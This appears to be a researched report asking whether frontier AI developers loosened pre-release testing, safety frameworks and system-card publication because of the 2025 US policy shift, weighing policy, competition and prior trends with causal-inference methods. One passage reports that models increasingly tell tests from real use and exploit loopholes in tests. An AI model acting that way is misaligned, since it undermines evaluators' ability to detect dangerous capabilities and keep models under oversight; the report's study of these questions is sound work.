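# Did frontier AI developers loosen their safety practices because of the 2025 policy turn?

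## The safety practices in question and the policy turn of 2025

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a handful of others. Since about 2023, the leading ones have tested new models for dangerous abilities before release and published commitments about what they would do if they found any. In 2025, several of these companies rewrote their commitments, gave testers less time with some models, and published some safety documents late or not at all. That year, the US government also shifted its priorities from AI safety to competitiveness and growth, and some other governments partly did the same.

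Whether the policy turn caused developers to loosen their safety practices affects what reversing it would achieve. If developers relaxed because governments stopped pressing them, renewed pressure should bring the old practices back. A return to the old policy would have much less effect if they relaxed because rivals were releasing models faster, or if they had begun to relax before the government changed.

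### What a developer does before a release

Training gives a model many abilities that its developer did not specifically plan and has to test for. In pre-release testing, the developer or outsiders evaluate a model's safety before the public can use it. Much of this testing concerns a few severe dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act outside their operators' control.

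A capability test for biological weapons might consist of questions about laboratory problems that normally only a trained virologist could solve. In a more expensive version, two groups of novices attempt the same harmless stand-in task, one with the model and one with only the internet, and testers compare how far they get. For cyberattacks, testers can have the model attack a practice network and record how much of it the model breaks into. Testers often run these trials on a version of the model with little or no safety training, because refusals make it hard to measure what the model can do.

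Developers also let outsiders test unreleased models. These testers include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent organisations, such as METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. They may have expertise that the company lacks, and they have less reason to want the launch to go ahead. But the developer normally decides whether to invite them, how long they get, and how much of the model they can examine.

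All this work has become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A developer who gave testers the same number of days in 2025 as in 2023 would therefore probably have gained less assurance from the testing.

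If the tests turn up something worrying, the developer adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous content, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Testers then try to get around the safeguards. Finally, the company's own executives usually decide whether to release the model, sometimes on the advice of an internal safety committee. The same executives are responsible for the launch date and the revenue.

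The public learns about these practices mainly from the system card, which some companies call a model card. In it, a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results. For most outsiders it is the only detailed evidence that the tests took place, so its timing matters as well as its content. When a developer publishes the card weeks after releasing the model, people are using the model before anyone outside the company can check the developer's reasoning.

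### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers use these frameworks to try to settle the main points in advance, so that each release decision depends less on the mood at the time. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each is built around capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

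The logic is if-then. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, then the developer will release it only with filters that block the relevant questions and with tighter protection of the weights. Something close to this happened in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, multiple companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out this kind of help to novices. This was more cautious than waiting for proof that the danger existed.

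The example also shows that applying a rule that looks mechanical can take a lot of judgement. Someone has to decide how much help counts as meaningful, how sure the testers must be, and which filters are good enough. A developer can therefore loosen its framework without deleting the threshold. Loosening here means any change that makes a safety practice less demanding, less certain or less visible. Examples include requiring more proof that a model has crossed the threshold and changing "will" to "may" in a commitment. The clearest case is the removal of a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate.

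The number of safety frameworks is a poor guide to their strength. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and they describe this as an expansion of the industry's commitments. The commitments did expand in breadth, but the total includes updates that weakened a framework as well as those that strengthened one.

These practices were mostly voluntary until 2025. No US federal law required developers to test a model for biological risks or to withhold it if the results were bad, although a 2023 executive order required some reporting to the government. The closest thing to an international rule was a set of promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to publish safety frameworks. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, found that many signatories had kept their promises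 by February 2025.

A few jurisdictions have since begun to legislate, but Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management as voluntary in early 2026. Rost (2026) goes further in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, saying that the laboratories' voluntary commitments are what govern the most capable systems in practice. This is one author's judgement, but it fits the legal position. A developer could usually drop a practice without breaking any law, so the pressure to keep it came from reputation, the views of staff and customers, the expectation of future regulation, or the attention of officials.

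### The policy turn, by date

The policy turn is the shift in government priorities from AI safety to competitiveness and growth. The starting date used here is 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. The main steps were:

- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that his predecessor, Joe Biden, had issued in October 2023. (An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies.) He did it through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda of the Biden years at once, most of them on other subjects, and gave no reason specific to AI.
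- 23 January 2025: Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions that stood in the way, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. As CSIS recounts, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not.
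- 14 February 2025: The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening section concerns the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation".
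- 11 December 2025: Trump moved against state AI laws with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and tied some federal broadband money to the result.

The tone of AI policy clearly changed in 2025. At the Paris summit, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) summarised the speech as putting innovation ahead of regulation and international accords. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported his warning that overregulation would deter innovators "from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". Company executives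 were at the speech or nearby, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a broadcaster during the summit that Europe did not have to regulate more.

Policy changed less than the tone suggests, at least on testing. None of the US documents told developers to test less. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but it kept the institute's central function. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the July plan, contains a section on building the science of AI evaluation, as well as proposals to steer federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that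 the plan also provided for the government to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It added that the plan's key measures were only proposals.

The December order set in motion lawsuits, reviews and draft legislation for Congress, but did not itself strike down any state law. An earlier attempt to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress had failed.

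Policy outside the United States was more mixed still. Britain and America both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson quoted by CSIS objected that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", while the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Three days later the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the institute's new name in terms of economic growth, but Kyle insisted in the same press release that its work "won't change". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

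France had its own reasons for leaving safety in the background, since President Macron wanted to attract investment. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, so its theme can hardly have come from an American president three weeks into office. Part of the turn was therefore under way before its official starting date.

### Three explanations

The timing suggests reduced government pressure as an explanation. On this account, developers had kept up some burdensome practices because they expected regulation or wanted good standing with officials who cared about safety. Once the White House made clear that it saw regulation itself as the danger, companies risked less by testing less thoroughly or omitting a system card, even if no official asked them to change anything. The argument depends on how much pressure there had been to begin with and on whether the companies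 noticed its absence.

Commercial competition could have led to the same behaviour under any government. A rival may release first while a developer is still testing, and the specialists who run the tests and write the system cards are expensive. The pressure to test less grows as the leading models become closer in capability and more revenue is at stake. It also grows when one developer shortens its tests, because the others then have more to lose by keeping theirs long.

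The loosening may also have continued a trend from 2024, if test periods were already shrinking that year and companies were already failing to keep their own promises. That would weaken the case that the policy turn caused the loosening, because the turn could not have caused changes that began before it. The earlier trend would still need a cause, and competition is an obvious candidate.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and policy and competition are especially hard to separate. The White House justified its December order by citing "a race with adversaries for supremacy", so the policy was partly a response to competition, though more between countries than between companies. Companies also influenced the policy. CSET observed that the Action Plan's approach to state regulation closely matched what several major companies had requested when the government invited comments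 earlier in the year. A developer that lobbies for lighter rules while cutting its own safety work may be doing both for the same commercial reason. In that case, the loosening would coincide with the policy without being caused by it.

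## What evidence would show that policy was the cause

The claim that the policy turn made developers loosen their safety practices has four parts: a practice changed, the change was a loosening, it came after the turn, and it would not have happened without the turn. Anyone with the old and new versions of a document can check what changed, and usually when. It is much harder to say what would have happened otherwise, because nobody can observe a 2025 in which the White House kept its old policy. If a company weakened a commitment in, say, April 2025, the date alone does not prove that the policy turn was the cause.

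Some changes are also hard to classify as loosening. In February 2026 Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Policy less demanding by removing the pause commitment, but in the same revision it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, and counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. This choice is defensible, but it somewhat raises the number of weakened commitments.

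### Written commitments and conduct

A company's written commitments can change while its conduct stays the same. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it weakened a promise about the future but did not lower any safeguard already in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. A developer can also change its conduct without changing its framework, for example by giving its testers one week instead of four. Sociologists call this gap between the structure an organisation displays and the work it does "decoupling", and Zhu uses the idea to explain why developers announce new commitments more readily than weakened ones.

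Different pressures probably affect developers' safety frameworks and their testing. Developers write frameworks partly for officials to read, so they may revise the text when the officials change. Testing takes up staff time and delays launches, so commercial pressure is likely to affect it more directly. Evidence that politics changed the frameworks would therefore not show that it also shortened testing.

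### Six tests

If policy was the cause, the loosening should come after the turn. But publication dates are a poor guide to when a company decided on a change. A revision published in spring 2025 may have been in draft since the previous autumn. Companies could also have acted early, since they knew the result of the US election in November 2024 and could guess much of what would follow. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) handles this problem by separating the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. That helps less with the policy turn, which consisted of several decisions spread over a year. Late changes are also hard to attribute. Anthropic removed its pause commitment 13 months after Trump's inauguration, which left time for the turn to have an effect but also for many other possible causes to arise.

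One way to check the timing is to see whether developers were already loosening their practices before the policy turn. Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In that revision, Zhu found 47 existing commitments that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved to another document, and 10 that it had strengthened. (Language models did much of this classification, and no second person checked it independently.) The policy turn cannot have caused these changes unless Anthropic made them because it expected the policy turn.

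An earlier trend does not rule out the policy turn as a cause, however, because the turn could have sped the trend up. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes one approach to this problem, which is to assume that the bias in a comparison was no larger after a policy than before it, and then check whether an effect remains. Applied loosely here, this approach means that the loosening in 2025 supports the policy explanation only to the extent that it exceeded the loosening in 2024. Loosening in the last weeks of 2024 is hard to classify because, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out, a trend that starts before a policy may reflect anticipation of it, an unrelated difference between the groups, or both.

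Another test compares companies by their exposure to Washington, meaning how much each stands to gain or lose from the federal government through contracts, export rules or investigations. If policy was the cause, the more exposed companies should have loosened more. xAI looks highly exposed, since its owner, Elon Musk, worked for the administration in early 2025. Naver, a South Korean company, is far less exposed, yet Zhu found that its 2026 revision weakened, removed or relocated 11 commitments and strengthened 4, which a policy change in Washington does not easily explain. That count is rough, because the only public version of Naver's earlier policy is an English summary. Companies that differ in political exposure also differ in age, revenue and attitudes to safety, any of which could explain why one loosened more than another.

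A less obvious test is whether developers also loosened practices that the government never touched. Suppose that people who take a heart drug have fewer heart attacks, but also fewer car accidents. The drug is unlikely to prevent car accidents, so the people who take it are probably unusually careful, which may also explain some of the reduction in heart attacks. Epidemiologists call the car accidents a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid one. The suspected cause must not affect it, directly or indirectly, and the hidden influences the researcher is worried about must affect it in the same way as they affect the real outcome.

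One possible negative control for AI developers is how much they publish about a model's design, such as its size. Competition gives them a reason to publish less, and government safety policy put little pressure on them to disclose this information publicly. If these disclosures and safety testing declined together, competition would look like the common cause. The control is imperfect because a political message that regulation is over could make a company less open about everything. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, notes that a suspicious result may come from measurement error and a reassuring one from two biases that cancel out.

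Developers' stated reasons are useful evidence because only the company knows what it discussed. Anthropic (2026) attributed its 2026 revision to a combination of test results too ambiguous to make a public case about the danger, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements that are very hard for one company to meet alone. Firstpost reported that in a statement to Business Insider the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But companies choose which reasons to publish. A hostile political climate is a more respectable excuse than revenue, and a company that had cut its testing because officials no longer cared would be unlikely to say so publicly. Internal messages from before a decision would be far stronger evidence than an announcement after it.

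The last test is whether developers tighten their practices when government pressure returns. If they do, that suggests the pressure mattered, but it isn't conclusive. An alarming incident can frighten officials and developers at the same time, so the developers might have tightened even if the officials had done nothing. It is also inconclusive if developers don't tighten. Once a company has released a model without a system card and suffered little for it, it may see no reason to start publishing them again, even if politics had encouraged it to stop.

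### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the six tests to the three explanations.

| Test | Reduced government pressure | Commercial competition | Continued trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Loosening begins or speeds up after January 2025, or after the November 2024 election if companies anticipated the turn | Loosening follows rivals' releases and periods of close competition | No break around the turn |
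| Prior trend | Practices steady or tightening in 2024, or clearly slower loosening than in 2025 | Loosening in 2024 wherever competition was already strong | Loosening in 2024 at about the pace of 2025 |
| Comparison between companies | More loosening at companies more exposed to Washington | More loosening at companies under more commercial pressure, wherever they are based | Each company stays on its own earlier path |
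| Practices government never touched | Little change | Loosening there too, if the practice costs time or helps rivals | Whatever was already declining keeps declining |
| Stated reasons | Politics or the prospects for regulation | Rivals, cost and speed | Problems the company had identified before 2025 |
| Reversal | Tightening soon after pressure returns | Tightening only if rivals tighten too, or a rule binds them all | No response to a change in pressure |

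Timing is a weak way to separate policy from competition, because both changed in the same weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model that alarmed its American rivals, on the day of Trump's inauguration. Practices that the policy turn did not touch are more useful, because the two explanations predict different things about them. If policy later reversed and developers tightened their practices, the cause would be easier to identify in some cases than in others. A law that binds every developer removes the competitive penalty for careful testing, so tightening after such a law would fit the competition explanation as well. If developers tightened after only renewed official attention, that would be better evidence that official attention mattered.

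### Why the standard method fails

Difference-in-differences is a standard method in economics for estimating a policy's effect. Researchers measure how an outcome changed in a group the policy affected, then subtract the change in a similar group it did not affect. Roth and colleagues illustrate the method with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some states expanded Medicaid and others did not, so researchers can compare how the share of people with insurance changed in the two groups of states.

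In words, the effect is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the unexposed group. In symbols:

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the exposed group's average before and after the policy, and U₁ and U₂ are the unexposed group's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies exposed to the policy turn cut their average testing time from 60 days to 30, while unexposed companies cut theirs from 50 days to 40. The estimated effect of the policy turn is the difference between the two cuts, 30 − 10 = 20 days of lost testing. This estimate is correct only if the exposed companies would have lost the other 10 days anyway.

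That assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the policy the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if they started at different levels. The method also assumes that nobody reacted before the policy began, and that the policy's effect on one company did not spill over to another. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for AI developers.

Spillover is almost certain, because the companies sell similar products in one market. Suppose the unexposed companies in the example cut 10 days only because their exposed rivals had begun to release models faster. Without the policy turn, no company would have cut any days, so the true effect on the exposed companies was 30 days and the method's estimate of 20 is a third too low. The method can also overestimate the effect. If the exposed companies also faced the strongest competition and would have cut 25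 days without the policy turn, the true effect was 5 days and the estimate is four times that.

There is also no group of developers that was unexposed to the policy turn. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all American or American-owned. Developers elsewhere compete with them, and some of those developers' governments also moved towards competitiveness. A researcher could still compare more exposed companies with less exposed ones, but would learn only whether the turn affected them differently. If the turn had made every company cut testing by exactly 20 days, the formula would give an effect of zero.

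Finally, there are very few companies to study. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve developers, and only seven of them had published more than one labelled version. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) explains that the usual ways of calculating uncertainty may be unreliable when a policy affects only one or a few units, even if the total sample is large. Counting more models does not solve this, because a hundred releases from five companies still reflect the decisions of five sets of executives.

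Zhu ran into this problem with a much narrower question. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make material changes to their frameworks. Readers could not fully identify 60% of the material changes from the developers' own accounts before that date, and 67% after it. These figures come from three revisions before the date and five after it, which are too few to show that the law backfired, and Zhu drew no causal conclusion from them.

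### Is competition a confounder or a mediator?

Competition could be related to the policy turn in two ways. It might be a confounder, a third event that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so can make them look linked. Or it might be a mediator, an event through which the cause produces its effect. With arrows for "causes", the two possibilities are:

- Confounder: policy turn ← competition → loosening
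- Mediator: policy turn → competition → loosening

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives medical examples of a confounder and a mediator. Age raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so it confounds the relationship between them. Poverty can lead to a worse diet, which can then damage the heart, so diet mediates the effect of poverty on heart disease.

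If competition was a confounder, fear of losing to rivals led the government to drop its safety agenda and companies to cut their testing. Both would have happened even if the companies had ignored the government. If competition was a mediator, the government's talk of dominance and its promises of lighter regulation led companies to expect faster releases from their rivals, and they shortened their tests to keep up. In that case, policy caused the shorter testing by increasing competition.

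Whether competition is a confounder or a mediator affects how to treat evidence about it. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of policy should remove the influence of a confounder but not of a mediator, because removing a mediator's influence would also remove part of the effect being measured. Schuler and colleagues stress that statistical analysis generally cannot distinguish the two, so the researcher has to decide from knowledge of the case.

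Dates help show whether competition was a confounder or a mediator. Leaving aside anticipation, the policy turn cannot have caused competition that was already intense in mid-2024, but it may have caused at least some of any increase during 2025. Competition may therefore have been a confounder at the start and a mediator later.

### When causes combine

The explanations can also both be true if neither cause would have been enough alone. Competition could give a developer a reason to loosen its safety practices, while weaker government pressure and the absence of rules allow it to do so.

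Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in the second version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In that event, Anthropic said, it would also press the US government to regulate. Before 2025, then, the company already foresaw a situation in which competition pushed it towards weaker safeguards and only government action could remove that pressure.

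If the causes combined like this, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the loosening was due to policy, because none of it would have happened without both the competition and the absence of rules.

The policy turn counts as a cause only if it removed pressure that was holding developers back or prevented rules that would otherwise have arrived. The lack of effective regulation that Anthropic complains about is not enough to show this, because it already existed under Biden.

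## How much government pressure there was to lose

Before 2025 the US government had several ways to press a developer to be careful. It could demand reports, watch whether the developer kept its public pledges, test its models, threaten to legislate, or treat it more or less favourably. Britain also tested models and helped to collect pledges. We need to establish whether each of these methods worked before January 2025 and weakened afterwards.

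### The legal duty to report

Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the main federal legal duty aimed at frontier models. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, says section 4.2 imposed testing and reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over national defence. In practice the duty was mostly to report. A company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do something dangerous).

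The duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about a fifth of that, so few if any models released before 2025 were large enough, although companies also had to report plans for models above the threshold. On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter and answer its questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that the reports would cover plans for the next six months. They would also cover computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the model threshold in about 12 days at full speed. The public comment period closed on 11 October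 2024, and FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rule-making, lists the rule only as a proposal.

Any reports went to the Commerce Department, not the public, so outsiders cannot tell how fully developers complied. Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day in office by revoking Biden's executive order. He could do this alone because no Act of Congress had imposed the duty.

The end of the reporting duty was the clearest loss of pressure in the policy turn, but it probably had little effect on testing. Under their own safety frameworks, the leading developers already ran most of the tests they had to report. At most, the duty gave them one more reason not to skip a test, since officials might have noticed a report with few results.

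### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The signatories promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

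*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on the evidence available by 31 December 2024, so it gives a useful picture of compliance just before the policy turn. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used external red-teamers or had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They disagreed in about a quarter of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled those. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

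The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had also had the least time to comply.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

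Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish the details. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because the study has no measure of what the companies would have done without the pledges. For example, every company published something about its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues say the market encourages. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score is weak evidence of pressure from the White House.

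Government pressure was already weak before the policy turn. Wang and colleagues point out that the government created no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their pledges. The policy turn did not cancel the pledges, which by their own terms last until regulation covers the same issues. The pressure that disappeared came from an administration that had promised to remind companies of their responsibilities.

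In September 2026, Trump got six companies to sign a one-page accord that provides for internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by company boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called it "morally binding". Like the Biden pledges, it came without a published plan for checking compliance, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By October, a new presidential task force was considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

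### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI and several companies from outside the United States. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France, but there was no penalty for breaking the promises.

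The deadline seems to have worked, at least in getting companies to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, days before the Paris summit and after Trump had taken office on 20 January. If developers had decided by then that nobody cared about safety promises any more, these companies could have kept their frameworks private. But they had presumably done most of the drafting in 2024, and arriving without a framework would have embarrassed them at a summit hosted by France, not the US. The commitments set no date after the summit for anyone to check on the companies.

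OpenAI reported on its own record in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it prepared for Paris. It said it remained committed to its earlier promises, and as evidence it listed six system cards published since 2023, its work with outside testers, and its agreements with the US and British institutes. It also said it was already revising its Preparedness Framework in light of the past year's experience, so some of the thinking behind that revision predates the policy turn.

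The account is less convincing where outsiders had checked the same claims. OpenAI pointed to its insider-threat safeguards and said its system cards covered the models' limitations and appropriate uses. A few weeks earlier, Wang and colleagues had looked for public evidence of all three and had not found enough to award the points. OpenAI's description of its system cards also follows the 2023 pledge almost word for word, so it partly restates the promise instead of showing that the company kept it.

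### Government testing

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. OpenAI says the US and British institutes then tested o1-preview and o1. The agreements were voluntary, and no other signatory of the White House pledges had one. Google, Meta and xAI therefore had no such agreement to lose when policy changed in 2025.

Government testing continued after the renaming. In May 2026 the US centre, housed in the standards agency NIST and by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.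 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that the centre's core function had stayed largely the same. The article described every major US laboratory as taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies it named.

The figure of 40 has no breakdown by year, so it cannot show whether testing slowed for a time in 2025. But by the spring of 2026, more companies had testing agreements with the US government than under Biden.

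The centre's position was still fragile. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, citing a White House official's complaint about poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Developers face less public pressure when results are not published. But Congress began asking about the missing reports only in August 2026, so they are unlikely to explain what developers did in 2025.

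The British institute also continued to evaluate models and publish findings under its new name. Rost stresses that it has little power to act on them. It cannot compel a company to provide a model, require changes or block a release, and if a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute had these weaknesses from the start. Rost does identify one loss after the policy turn, when the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments with other countries' institutes.

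In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up a new voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days before public release, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One (2026). The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

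Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding this arrangement is, because the threshold for inclusion is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials had finalised the detailed framework in August without publishing it.

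### The threat of legislation

Companies have more reason to keep voluntary promises when they expect a law to follow, either to be ready for the law or to persuade legislators that it is unnecessary. Biden's order made federal regulation look more likely. It required the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations (Federal Register, 2023). It also required officials to take steps towards making some AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. These provisions instructed officials to study and prepare but set no rules for developers.

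The more immediate threat came from California, whose legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. In effect, it would have turned much of a voluntary safety framework into law.

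OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

Almost four months before the federal turn, Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the strongest regulation that developers had reason to expect. Most of the bill would have applied from the start of 2025, so if he had signed it, developers would have been under binding safety duties when Trump took office. Anthropic published the weakened version of its policy 16 days after the veto. That is probably too soon for the veto to have caused the revision, but some expected regulation and some written commitments were already weakening in the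 autumn before the federal turn.

Trump's return then made a strict federal law less likely. In December 2025, he ordered the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws, according to the White House text. In March 2026, the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

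But pressure from the states continued, and California and New York both passed laws on frontier models in 2025. A developer deciding in mid-2025 whether to keep up its safety practices would have seen strict federal rules as unlikely and state rules as increasingly likely.

### Political favour

Governments can also influence companies through contracts, appointments and investigations. No document sets out what a company must do to stay in favour, so nobody can measure compliance. A reputation for safety probably helped a company in Washington under Biden, but it has at times been a disadvantage under Trump, judging by the treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

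Tom's Hardware reports that in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Punishing a company for keeping a restriction goes well beyond losing interest in safety. Tom's Hardware also reports that the testing centre then lost its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

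But both episodes happened in 2026, and they do not show that any company loosened its practices in 2025 to please officials. The Pentagon dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about tests or system cards. During the same period, Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with the government, so an administration that was hostile to one of a company's restrictions could still want to test its models.

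### Which pressures could have mattered

Of these pressures, the expectation of regulation is the most likely to have had a large effect. A law would have applied to every major developer, including those without testing agreements, and companies could change their plans as soon as a law looked less likely. But this pressure had already begun to fall with the SB 1047 veto, and it partly recovered when states passed laws. On timing alone, it could better explain some loosening between late 2024 and mid-2025 than a decline that continued through 2026.

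Officials' attention could have had a smaller effect, mainly on practices that take little effort. If publishing a system card on time takes a few extra days of staff work, the prospect of an awkward call from the White House might be enough to make a company do it. Without that prospect, the company might publish late. The same call would be much less likely to make it delay a valuable launch by a month for more testing. Lost attention would therefore explain late documents better than severely shortened tests.

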